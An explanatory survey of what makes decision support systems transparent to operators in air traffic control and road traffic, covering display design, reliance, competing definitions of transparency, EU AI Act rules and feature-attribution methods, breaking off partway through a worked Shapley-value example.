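# What makes decision support systems transparent to their operators in safety-critical domains

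## Decision support, its operators and what they need to know

A decision support system is software that predicts, warns or recommends while a person remains responsible for deciding or intervening. Air traffic controllers, drivers and road traffic control room staff use such systems in jobs where a wrong decision can kill people.

In a simple case from air traffic control, two aircraft are flying at the same height on tracks that will cross. Controllers call this a conflict, meaning a prediction that two aircraft will come closer than the rules allow. Software draws a line on the radar screen from one of the aircraft to show the heading it should take. A specific recommendation of this kind is called an advisory. The controller can press a button to make the aircraft turn as advised, alter the advice, or discard it and solve the problem another way. In *Personalized and transparent AI support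 for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues put 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden in roughly this position in a simulator. The controllers would often keep the advised aircraft and direction but "nudge" the heading by, say, five degrees before executing it.

A bare line on the screen shows where the aircraft should go, but not why or how far apart the two aircraft will pass. Some of the advisories came from an optimising algorithm that ignored controllers' habits. It aimed for gaps of 6.6 and 7.7 nautical miles in the Italian sessions and more than 10 in the Swedish ones. A controller who likes to leave about 7 miles would have little reason to change a turn that leaves 6.6 and good reason to trim one that leaves 10.7, but would need to see the distance on the screen to judge this. One version of the display added coloured zones marking unsafe headings, and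 another added both the zones and a text giving the target distance. These additions are explanations, meaning information added to an output to show why the system produced it.

Transparency is the broader and more disputed term. It roughly means how far an operator can tell what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next, though researchers disagree on whether it is a property of the software, the person or the relation between them. Operators do not always want more of it. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) found in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* that air traffic controllers look for explanations less when an advisory matches the plan they already had.

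### Informing, recommending and acting

Decision support systems differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Conflict detection only gives information. FlightGlobal reported on trials of one such tool by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The tool alerts controllers to possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, but if a controller ignores the alert, the aircraft fly on and the conflict remains. With an advisory, the software recommends a specific action, but still no aircraft turns unless the controller responds. Other systems carry out the planned action unless the operator stops them, so the operator has to notice the action, judge it and object within a short time.

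Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe CODA, a prototype assistant that switches between all three arrangements. For a routine change of transponder code, the number by which radar identifies an aircraft, CODA in manual mode monitors and informs. In the next mode it proposes to take over the task and waits for approval. In the strongest mode it takes over, notifies the controller and allows a moment for a veto. The designers limit all three modes to support tasks that do not directly affect the distance between aircraft, and whether CODA may help depends more on an instruction's purpose than on its type. For example, it may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but the controller handles one that keeps two aircraft apart.

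The tools in working control rooms mostly inform controllers rather than recommend actions. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that today's tools identify conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do. In March 2024 the Eurocontrol centre at Maastricht, which supervises up to 5,500 flights a day, introduced a display called LORD that goes further. According to TU Delft (2024), whose research lies behind it, LORD shows the whole range of safe and unsafe actions, whereas the earlier software only flagged conflicts. LORD does not recommend a particular action, so the controller sees which headings and speeds would be unsafe and chooses among the rest.

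Few tools that do more than display safe options have reached operations. In *Solution Space Path Planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) attribute this to limited acceptance, which they say arises because controllers cannot follow how the algorithms work, or because the algorithms miss operational constraints or approach the problem in a way no controller would. Displays of safe options avoid much of this because they are easy to read, but Zou and colleagues also mention that controllers who choose for themselves often miss the most efficient route.

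### Who the operators are and how long they have

An en-route controller handles aircraft between airports, in a block of airspace called a sector. Any two aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* uses the same 5-mile figure for the US, but requires more in some cases because large aircraft leave turbulence behind them. For example, a "heavy" aircraft directly behind a "super" aircraft, which is larger still, needs 6 miles of separation when the super is flying low and slow.

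Controllers aim for more than the minimum separation. Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work for the British air traffic company NATS, explain that trainees learn to leave aircraft in a state where the minimum will hold even if the controller gives no further instructions. A controller looking at an advised turn therefore has to check both that it keeps the aircraft 5 miles apart and that it will still be safe if the radio frequency gets busy and the next call comes late.

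The time available for that judgement varies. A conflict 20 minutes away can wait, and a second controller, the planner, may do some of the work. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes the planner's job as coordinating the movement of aircraft between adjacent sectors. Controllers have far less time when a conflict is close. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) reports a simulator trial in which aircraft turned amber 60 seconds before a loss of separation, and red with an audible alarm at 30. In the same trial, nine trainees received advice that did not match their own way of solving the conflict. They took a median of 10.2 seconds to respond with one display and 13.3 with another, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the simulator ran at double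 speed, these delays equalled about 20 and 27 seconds of flight. An airliner at 480 knots covers more than two and a half miles in 20 seconds, half the required separation.

Flow managers work hours or days ahead, adjusting the distribution of flights and the staffing of sectors so that no controller gets more traffic than one person can handle. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) puts the start of this work at up to seven days before the day of operations, which leaves ample time to go through a recommendation. An explanation that takes two minutes to read may suit a flow manager but be useless to the controller who later handles the same flights.

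Drivers have the least time and, unlike controllers, no common training in the system they use. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres a second, so a warning about an obstacle 80 metres ahead leaves less than three seconds to brake or swerve. That is too little time to weigh the reasons for a collision warning, so drivers must learn most of what they need to know about it before the trip. Staff in road traffic control rooms watch cameras and sensor data for a whole network and decide whether to close a lane, lower a speed limit or send a patrol. They usually have minutes to decide, but they have less time when a vehicle has stopped in a live lane, because traffic keeps arriving while they check the camera.

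### Awareness, workload, trust and reliance

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For the controller with two converging aircraft, this means seeing that both are at the same height, understanding that their tracks cross, and expecting them to meet in, say, six minutes. A display may help a controller see the traffic without helping them anticipate it, and a single overall score for all three levels would hide that. *An explainable eye-tracking-based framework for enhanced level-specific situational awareness recognition* (2026) criticises existing research on controllers for concentrating on the overall score.

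Mental workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task uses. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) note that performance drops both when events come too fast and when they come too slowly. Advice from software can increase workload as well as reduce it. In one example from their simulator, the software proposes two turns for flight RYR448 so that it passes 7.2 nautical miles from another aircraft. A controller who would have solved the conflict differently now has two plans to compare. Some participants, especially students, came to doubt their own solutions when the software proposed something else.

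Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do its job, while reliance is what the operator does with the system's output. Procter and Rouncefield, who observed work in two UK operations rooms, describe controllers' trust in their tools as practical and conditional. Controllers learn when a tool needs checking, compare one tool with another when in doubt, and have been trained never to make decisions based on tools alone.

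Operators' reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it. In the 2015 trial by Westin and colleagues, five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, yet two people reported in the questionnaire afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In an earlier project, controllers rejected a quarter of the advisories that, unknown to them, came from their own previous solutions.

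### Why people who only monitor lose track

A person who only watches automation tends to lose track of the situation, which researchers call being "out of the loop". An air traffic controller who directs a turn without automation must first check the aircraft's height, heading and neighbours, and afterwards remembers what the turn was for. The controller's mental picture of the traffic is a by-product of doing this work. When automation does the work instead, the operator has to maintain the picture by deliberate checking, which is hard to keep up, even for a diligent operator, when few events demand attention and the system has been right for weeks. If the automation then fails or meets a case it cannot handle, the operator has to rebuild the picture, work out what the automation was doing and act in whatever time is left.

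Veyrié and colleagues summarise a long line of research on this problem but do not test it themselves. They add that the problem gets worse when operators cannot tell who currently owns a task or how control passes back to them. Experienced controllers told Cartocci and colleagues that they feared being out of the loop, but these reports do not measure whether that happened. Transparency could plausibly help, because a display of what the automation is doing and will do next would spare operators some of the work of rebuilding their understanding of the situation, provided they are still looking at the display.

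Skills also fade without practice. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation, the permission to work a particular sector. Procter and Rouncefield consider a software agent that could either recommend actions for the controller to accept or reject, or control the sector while the controller supervises. Their warning about lost skills concerns supervision, and they suggest rotating roles and continued hands-on work as possible remedies. The two arrangements can be similar in practice, however, because a controller who accepts every recommendation is close to supervising.

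### Following advice more often is not using it better

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In a hypothetical example, a system issues 100 advisories, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a controller works with three different displays.

| Display | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
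|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 4 | 64 | 76 |
| Persuasive explanation | 70 | 18 | 88 | 72 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 62 | 1 | 63 | 81 |

With the persuasive explanation, the controller follows far more advice but makes fewer correct decisions. With the explanation that exposes errors, the controller follows slightly less advice than with no explanation and makes better decisions. Even the last column can mislead, because a controller who accepted all the advice would score 80, more than with no explanation, while letting through all 20 wrong turns. Rejecting a sound turn wastes some time or fuel, while executing an unsound one can bring two aircraft dangerously close. An experiment therefore has to include some wrong advice and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

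Real advisories are harder to grade than this. Several different turns will usually resolve a conflict, and Westin and colleagues, in the study with 34 controllers, point out that the best choice depends partly on the controller. They argue that transparency should lower acceptance of a poor advisory, and that better understanding need not raise agreement. For example, a controller who understands that an advised turn would leave 10.7 miles between the aircraft may choose a smaller turn.

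### What each kind of evidence can measure

Computational tests measure fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. They involve no operator, so they cannot show whether the explanation would improve anyone's decisions. Researchers test this in controlled experiments by giving people the same task with and without the extra information, deliberately including wrong advice, and recording accuracy, response time, workload and situation awareness. However, the participants are often students, and the tasks are simplified. Simulator trials with controllers are closer to the real job but have few participants. Cartocci and colleagues had 21, half of whom were still in training.

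Interviews and observation are better at uncovering reasons. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched software handle simulated traffic. The controllers objected that the software treated one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots as a problem. At that rate, closing a 5-mile gap takes 25 minutes. An acceptance rate would not have revealed that objection, but a few sessions cannot establish how common it is or how it affects safety. Road studies can record behaviour in real traffic and sometimes count crashes, but the weather, the road and the driver all vary along with the system. Accident investigations reconstruct what an operator saw and did when something went badly wrong. Because they start from failures, they cannot show how often the same display helped someone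 avoid an accident.

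## Whether transparency belongs to the system, to its users or to the relation between them

Suppose an air traffic controller's screen shows two converging aircraft, and the software recommends that one of them turn 15 degrees to the right. A line marks the new heading. Coloured zones mark the headings that would bring the aircraft closer than 5 miles, and a label shows that they will pass 7 miles apart after the turn. A side panel lists the other turns the software evaluated and their scores.

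A trained controller looking at this screen reads the zones and the label within seconds and can judge whether the turn suits the rest of the traffic, but cannot tell where the scores come from. A trainee knows what the colours mean but is unsure whether 7 miles is generous or tight for this sector. The engineer who built the software can explain every score but does not know whether a controller should accept the turn.

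Whether a decision support system counts as transparent, and what a buyer or regulator should check, depend on how transparency is defined. If transparency is a property of the software, engineers can check it in a laboratory without operators. If it depends on what each operator knows, training can supply some of it, and the same product may be transparent in one control room and opaque in another. If operators achieve it only while working with the system, neither a laboratory test nor a training certificate is enough to establish it.

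### Transparency as a property of the software

Cartocci and colleagues call a system "transparent" only if a person can inspect and understand its workings directly. Their examples are sets of written rules and decision trees, which reach an output through a series of simple questions. They discuss other systems in terms of explainability, which relies on post hoc explanations, computed after the fact for a model that nobody can read directly. By this definition, the screen with the advised turn is equally transparent to the controller, the trainee and the engineer, because they all use the same software.

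There is a good argument for tying the definition of transparency to the model. If the model is a readable rule, anyone who doubts an explanation can check it against the rule, whereas a reader of a post hoc explanation depends on a second calculation that may misdescribe the model. A colourful display could make a controller feel well informed and still be wrong about why the software chose the turn. Such a display would count as transparent if feeling informed were enough. A definition tied to the model excludes it, and a certifier can apply that definition before the system has any users.

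The difficulty lies in the word "understand". A decision tree with 20 branches is easy to follow, but nobody could follow one with 20,000 during a shift, even though it is made of the same simple questions. Definitions in computer science often refer to a person. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes a black box as a system whose workings are opaque to its observer, and cites the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's definition of transparency as a human's ability to comprehend a model's mechanism. Cartocci and colleagues use two different standards. In one passage, revealing a neural network's architecture is enough to make a tool transparent, even if its outputs mean nothing to a controller. The definition they adopt for their own study also requires the workings to be understandable, so the same network would not count as transparent.

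Cartocci and colleagues class their own software as not transparent by design, but it is a hard case because its method can be described briefly and its scoring criteria are plain. The software is a genetic algorithm. It generates many candidate sets of flight paths, scores them on the duration of any conflicts, the length of the paths and the number of turns, and then alters and recombines mostly the best ones.

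The philosopher Kathleen Creel, as summarised in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), distinguishes between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how one particular run went, including its data and hardware. A controller who asks why the system recommends this turn now is asking about the run. An engineer could know how a genetic algorithm works and how its code carries it out, and still be unable to follow the long series of random changes that produced that turn.

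### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

Philosophers of science have mostly treated opacity as relative to a person, starting with Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. Under his 2009 definition, which *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) reproduces, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Anyone who calls the side panel opaque must therefore specify to whom, when, and which elements are relevant. The panel is opaque to the controller today but might not be after an afternoon with the engineer.

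Humphreys also described a stronger condition, essential opacity, which requires that it be impossible for a person, given their nature, to know all the relevant elements (his wording is given in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, 2026). In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) interprets this impossibility as a practical one, caused by limits on time, money or computing power. On this reading, a system could be essentially opaque to a controller with ten seconds to respond but only difficult to understand for an engineer with a week.

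Taken literally, the word "all" makes the definition too strict to be useful, since hardly anyone knows every relevant element of a large program. Zednik avoids this problem by tying relevance to a person's role. In his example of software that assesses loans, three people need mostly different knowledge. The clerk who enters the data needs to know the format for a date of birth. The colleague who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. An engineer who wants to change the system's behaviour needs to know the variables between input and output.

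Zednik adds that people who make decisions often need to know what in the world a system is responding to, rather than how its software works inside. He retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. It sorted the pictures correctly, but only because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud. An officer deciding whether to fire would need to know that the network was responding to the weather, and a list of its internal settings would not show this in a usable form. Similarly, a controller would need to know whether an advised turn responds to the other aircraft or to, say, an error in the wind data.

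This view explains why disclosing more may not improve an operator's understanding, as with the scores in the side panel. But Zednik's version assigns the trained controller and the trainee the same needs because they have the same role. He acknowledges that people in the same role differ in training and background, but leaves those differences aside. Humphreys's definition distinguishes the controller from the trainee because it depends on what each person knows.

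Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research agency, places transparency entirely in the user by defining it as an operator's awareness of what an autonomous system is doing and intends to do. Bhaskara then asks whether transparency improves situation awareness, but if transparency is already a kind of awareness, part of the answer is true by definition, which is a problem for experiments. In practice, all five experiments in the review varied the information on a screen. Only one measured situation awareness, and it distinguished this from transparency by questioning the participants separately.

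Operators may not need this knowledge at all. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends the view that a person's justification for believing an algorithm's output rests on the algorithm's reliability. The usual assumption is that people are justified if they have been shown the path that led to the output and have reason to believe the algorithm took it. If reliability is enough, a controller who has seen a tool give sound advice for years could then be justified in following it without knowing how it works. This only partly solves the problem for operators, because a good record does not help them tell which advisories are bad.

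### Transparency as something people achieve at work

Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers experienced transparency as a "situated, ATCO-centred, achievement" (an ATCO is an air traffic control officer). They mean that controllers made sense of the software by comparing its actions with their own moment-by-moment view of the sector, including which aircraft mattered and what a good plan would be. To do this, the controllers used what sociologists call members' methods, the shared ways people in a group make everyday activity understandable to one another.

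On this account, the screen with the advised turn becomes transparent or opaque to someone only when they try to make sense of it. The controller might do so by noticing that a left turn would cut across a stream of arrivals, and by remembering a similar case from the day before. The trainee has learned some of these methods and is still learning the rest. The engineer has different methods, suited to finding faults in code. An hour later, in heavier traffic, the controller may fail to make sense of an identical display.

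One of the two programs in the study was rule-based, the kind of system that Cartocci and colleagues would call transparent. It still baffled the controllers when it kept an aircraft on an assigned heading for no reason they could see. This is evidence against the idea that a readable model is enough, but not a refutation, because the controllers saw which aircraft the program treated as relevant and what instructions it gave, and never studied the rules. They may not have wanted to. They were looking for a reason that a competent colleague might have had, and a readable rule does not always provide one.

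The account is hard to turn into a specification. A buyer who wrote "controllers shall make sense of this in use" into a contract could test it before delivery only by having controllers use the system for long enough to find out. Procter and colleagues do not hold to the account throughout, since they begin by defining transparency as a property that software has if it supports explainability and interpretability, by which they mean showing how and why it makes a decision. Their findings are also preliminary. They do distinguish understanding the software from approving of it, observing that its behaviour can be transparent and safe and still not earn trust, because it falls short of controllers' professional standards.

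### What a display should supply

Several models have been proposed to guide what designers put on the screen. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has dominated research on human operators. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory for people working with "agents", meaning robots or software that act with some independence. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Under this definition, transparency is a property of the interface but is measured by its effect on the operator.

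The model sorts information into three levels:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. In the example, this is the 15-degree right turn and the aim of keeping the two aircraft apart.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning and the constraints behind the proposal, such as a closed military area that rules out a left turn.
- Level 3 covers the predicted result, the chance of success and the uncertainty. The display might show that the aircraft will pass 7 miles apart, or 6 if the wind is stronger than forecast.

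The levels correspond to perceiving, understanding and anticipating, which the engineer Mica Endsley describes as the three parts of situation awareness. In Endsley's account each part builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues do not require the levels of a display to do so. They suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. A screen that leaves out level 2 could therefore be transparent enough for a controller who has only seconds to act.

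Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust. The aim is appropriate reliance, so people should trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. They also expect extra information to add to the operator's workload, because the operator has to read it.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later account by the same research group, treats transparency as a two-way exchange. If the software shows the constraints behind its plan, a person who knows that one of them no longer matters can tell it to plan without that one. For example, if the controller has heard that the military area reopened at noon, the software can use that information to change the turn. In this account, transparency depends on what the person and the software each make available to the other, not only on what the screen shows.

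*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) had already listed a wider range of information. Four of its categories concern the robot: its purpose, its current task and progress, how it analyses data, and its information about its surroundings. Purpose includes whether the robot might ever override a human instruction, and when. Lyons describes a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life will wait, but one who believes it is returning to base will suspect a fault.

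His other two categories concern the people. The robot should show what division of labour it is working to and what it has detected about the operator's condition, such as fatigue or overload. On this view, a car that has classed its driver as drowsy would have to tell the driver. Lyons and Havig express the same idea as a need for shared awareness and shared intent between people and machines.

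Lyons differs most from the SAT model in holding that transparency can come from training as well as from the interface. A controller can learn a system's purpose and methods in a classroom, which leaves the screen free for information that changes from minute to minute. Lyons also urges caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because a deep understanding of the system could change how people rely on it. If he is right, experiments with students may underrate or overrate how useful a display is to trained operators.

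Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* that designers had applied the SAT model inconsistently, even within the laboratory that created it. Content that belonged to one level appeared in the display for another. Results for "level 2 transparency" in different experiments may therefore concern quite different information.

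### Seeing into the system and seeing through it

The word "transparent" is also ambiguous because it can describe a glass case that displays a mechanism or a window that nobody notices. Skraaning and colleagues call these seeing-into and seeing-through transparency. Researchers who study human operators usually mean that the operator can see into the automation and observe its goals, activities and inner workings. Engineers who work on remote control of robots or computer networking usually mean seeing through, where the technology works so well that the user seems to deal directly with the task. The two meanings call for opposite designs, and Skraaning and colleagues propose the word "apparency" for seeing into.

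Sometimes a system should be transparent in the sense that operators see through it without noticing how it works. Electronic stability control corrects a car's skid without informing the driver of its reasoning, and it saves thousands of lives a year. The same approach contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which pilots fought a hidden automatic function that faulty sensor data had set off. Skraaning and colleagues conclude that whether to aim for this kind of transparency depends on the circumstances. Until something goes wrong, an operator can't distinguish a system that is unobtrusive because it works well from one that is merely concealed.

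Skraaning and colleagues place a translucent box between the glass box and the black box. It gives operators a simplified rationale for automation that they could not follow in full, as post hoc explanations do. Skraaning and colleagues think this may be the most that operators can expect from the more intelligent systems likely to reach nuclear plants.

The coloured zones in the example fit neither description well, because they neither reveal how the software searched for a turn nor hide the software. They show which headings are unsafe, and those headings would be unsafe even if a person had proposed the turn. Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, call this domain transparency. Their taxonomy, developed for software that reroutes drones around airports, places it between operational transparency, which covers what the system proposes, its aims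 and the likely effects, and engineering transparency, which covers how the system arrived at the proposal. The table applies their seven categories to the advised turn.

| Kind | Category | What the screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Solution | Turn right 15 degrees now and rejoin the route in four minutes |
| Operational | Purpose or intent | Keep the aircraft apart with the shortest detour |
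| Operational | Expected outcomes | They pass 7 miles apart, or 3 without the turn |
| Domain | Domain constraints | The headings that would break the 5-mile limit |
| Engineering | Explored solutions | The other turns the software tried |
| Engineering | Cost function and values | The score for each of those turns |
| Engineering | Computational process | The order in which the software tried and dropped them |

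Domain constraints link the other two kinds because they limit both the acceptable solutions and the area the algorithm needs to search. They are also easy to show visually. For example, a drone's remaining power can appear as a battery symbol or as a map outline around everywhere the drone can still reach. The outline takes more work to draw, but an operator can see at once whether a proposed route stays inside it.

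The engineer in the example would go to the bottom three rows and the controller to the top four. Zou and Borst expect this division to change when automation fails, because an operator facing a strange result may want to know how the system produced it. They criticize the SAT model for not explicitly covering an agent's internal process.

In a questionnaire testing the taxonomy, 12 licensed controllers and 12 drone experts from Europe and China rated how useful 20 pieces of information would be in imagined scenarios. They generally preferred operational to engineering information in normal operations, and considered transparency especially important when automation fails. When they sorted the 20 items into their own groups, the groups were close to those in the taxonomy, which supports its categories as a natural way to divide the information. The respondents did not have to supervise any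 traffic, so the questionnaire provides little evidence about whether the items they preferred would help in practice.

### Changing only the training, or only the model

The disagreement about where transparency lies becomes clearer when only one thing changes. In the table, the display is the same before and after the change.

| View of transparency | Only the training changes | Only the model changes |
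|---|---|---|
| Property of the software | It stays the same, even if people understand more | It rises or falls with how readable the new model is |
| Relative to the user | It rises if people learn what their job requires them to know | It can fall for experienced users, whose knowledge describes the old model |
| Achieved in use | It changes only if people come to check advice differently at work | Controllers have to make sense of the software's behaviour again |

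Suppose a developer replaces a neural network with a short list of readable rules and tells nobody. If transparency is a property of the software, it has improved. But an air traffic controller who learned over a year that the system usually turns the slower aircraft may now see it turn the faster one without explanation. The system has become harder for that controller to follow, although an engineer would find it easier.

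In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title phrase for situations in which users cannot tell why the same input now leads to a different output. They trace the problem to a mismatch between a change in the system and what particular users can take in, given their role and time. The developer may have kept no usable record of the change, or the record may be buried in technical documents or too technical to help. A doctor in acute care may have access to the documentation but no realistic chance to read it, and a controller in the middle of a shift is in much the same position.

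Announcing every update would not solve this, because users would soon have too many notices to read. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that developers set thresholds in advance and notify users only of changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. For example, developers would report a new tendency to turn the faster aircraft but not a small gain in computing speed. Ferrario and Hatherley support the proposal with a medical example and have not tested it on users, so the right thresholds for air traffic control are unknown.

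The training column is less decisive. If half the controllers in a centre took a course on the software and became better at rejecting its bad advice, someone who locates transparency in the user would say that transparency rose. Someone who locates it in the software could accept the same result and say that the controllers' understanding rose but transparency did not change. No experiment can settle this disagreement, because the two sides agree about what happened and differ over what "transparency" means.

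The choice of word still has consequences. A purchaser who uses the narrow sense may stop checking once the model proves readable. The relational sense includes the user and fits more of the cases: the silent update, the scores that only an engineer can read, and the 20,000-branch tree. Its drawback is that calling a system transparent then means little without specifying to whom, for what task and in how much time.

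### What European rules require

European rule-makers have mostly described transparency as a relation between a system and its users. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides transparency into traceability, explainability and open communication about a system's limitations. In the definition that Cartocci and colleagues quote, explainability is the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and "appropriate timing". Because the definition includes timing, the same explanation could satisfy it for a flow manager and fail it for a controller. Unlike EASA, Cartocci and colleagues use "transparency" and "explainability" for two different things.

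Two articles of the EU's 2024 AI Act deal with the subject, both for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough by design for "deployers" to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limitations. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority. For a road traffic control room, that is normally the road authority rather than the person at the desk.

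Article 14 deals more directly with the operator. It requires a system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. Neither article requires a model that people can read directly, so a neural network could comply if its interface and instructions were good enough.

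The Act also places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems. They must make sure that the people overseeing the systems are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A 2026 amendment weakened a broader duty. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now they have to take measures to support its development.

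The Act is still weak on updates, because it requires a new assessment for only some of the changes that would confuse an experienced user. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, a change triggers a new assessment if the original one did not foresee it and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. Retraining within the limits already assessed does not, even when it alters the advice that operators see.

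Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. That rule is likely to matter for road control rooms, because public authorities run many of them.

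Road and air traffic fall under different parts of the Act. Annex III, as adopted in 2024, lists safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, so Articles 13 and 14 apply directly to such a system in a road control room from December 2027. The annex does not list air traffic control. The Act instead amends the EU's civil aviation regulation, so that aviation rule-makers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules on AI safety components. The August 2028 date therefore does not by itself make the two articles apply to an air traffic controller's advisory tool.

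The EU regulates cars in a similar way, through its rules on vehicle approval. Warnings about the same stopped lorry can therefore come under different regimes, depending on whether they appear on a control room screen or a driver's dashboard. It is also not always clear which road tools count as high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission issued draft guidelines on that classification at about the time of the amendment.

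## How explanation methods work

Developers can help operators understand a system's output either by building a model that people can read directly or by computing explanations for an unreadable model afterwards. The choice affects both what the system can do and how easy it is to follow.

Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, propose Agent Mallard, a rule-based planning program designed to be readable. To keep its rules manageable and readable, Mallard needs airspace where aircraft follow predefined GPS-guided routes. It can then choose among a limited set of lanes and levels instead of steering each aircraft freely. According to Kent and colleagues, programs that learn or optimise perform well but are hard to verify and explain, while rule-based programs are easy to read but rarely check whether a plan stays safe under uncertainty.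 Mallard therefore simulates the traffic with random variation while resolving conflicts.

Without fixed routes, the reasons for turning an aircraft can quickly become too complex for a short list of rules. Procter and colleagues showed controllers two programs, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk is rule-based and marks an aircraft as relevant if it might come too close to the one the controller has selected. Falcon searches for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies which aircraft affect that plan. It then adds the aircraft that affect those and plans for the whole group at once, so an instruction to one aircraft may depend on another that it would never have encountered. Falcon's display circles the relevant aircraft and draws all their plans. The controllers saw the benefit of complete plans but found Hawk easier to interpret.

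Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the turn currently on the screen, and a global explanation covers the whole model's behaviour. Controllers and flow managers mostly need local explanations during a shift, while an engineer or regulator deciding whether to allow the system into a control room needs a global one. A readable model can supply both, because the rules that produce one output are among the rules that make up the whole model.

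Feature permutation is a simple global method for explaining an unreadable model. Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues use it in *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model* to study software that recommends which runways an airport should open for arrivals and departures. They shuffle one input, such as visibility, across all past cases and measure how much the error grows. The result can show that visibility matters overall, but not why the software recommends a particular runway change. It can also mislead when two inputs carry nearly the same information, because the model can still rely on one while the other is shuffled.

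### Dividing one prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to a single output. Take-off delay is a convenient example because the output is a number of minutes. Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, study this task with 7.6 million records of European flights from 2019. The records have 42 features, covering matters such as the weather, the preceding flights and restrictions on traffic. The two attribution methods they examine, SHAP and LIME, both explain a prediction as a sum:

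g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₘz′ₘ

The baseline φ₀ (phi zero) is the model's average output over the data. Each later φ is one feature's contribution, and the z′ beside it is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent. With every feature present, the baseline and the contributions should add up to the model's prediction or come close to it.

In an invented case, a model predicts that a flight will leave 34 minutes late. The aircraft is arriving late from its previous trip, and flow managers have restricted traffic along its route. Running the model with and without each problem gives four predictions:

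| Problems present | Predicted delay |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 minutes |
| Late inbound aircraft only | 22 minutes |
| Flow restriction only | 16 minutes |
| Both | 34 minutes |

The late aircraft alone adds 12 minutes to the baseline, and the restriction alone adds 6. Together they add 24 minutes, which is 6 more than the sum of their separate effects. Those 6 minutes appear only when both problems occur, perhaps because the late aircraft misses its slot and has to wait for another, so it is not obvious which problem to attribute them to.

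Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, settle this by averaging. In the original setting, players form a team and divide what it wins. Here the features are the players and the prediction is what they divide. The calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the amount that each one adds:

- If the late aircraft comes first, it adds 12 minutes (from 10 to 22), and the restriction then adds 12 (from 22 to 34).
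- If the restriction comes first, it adds 6 minutes (from 10 to 16), and the late aircraft then adds 18 (from 16 to 34).

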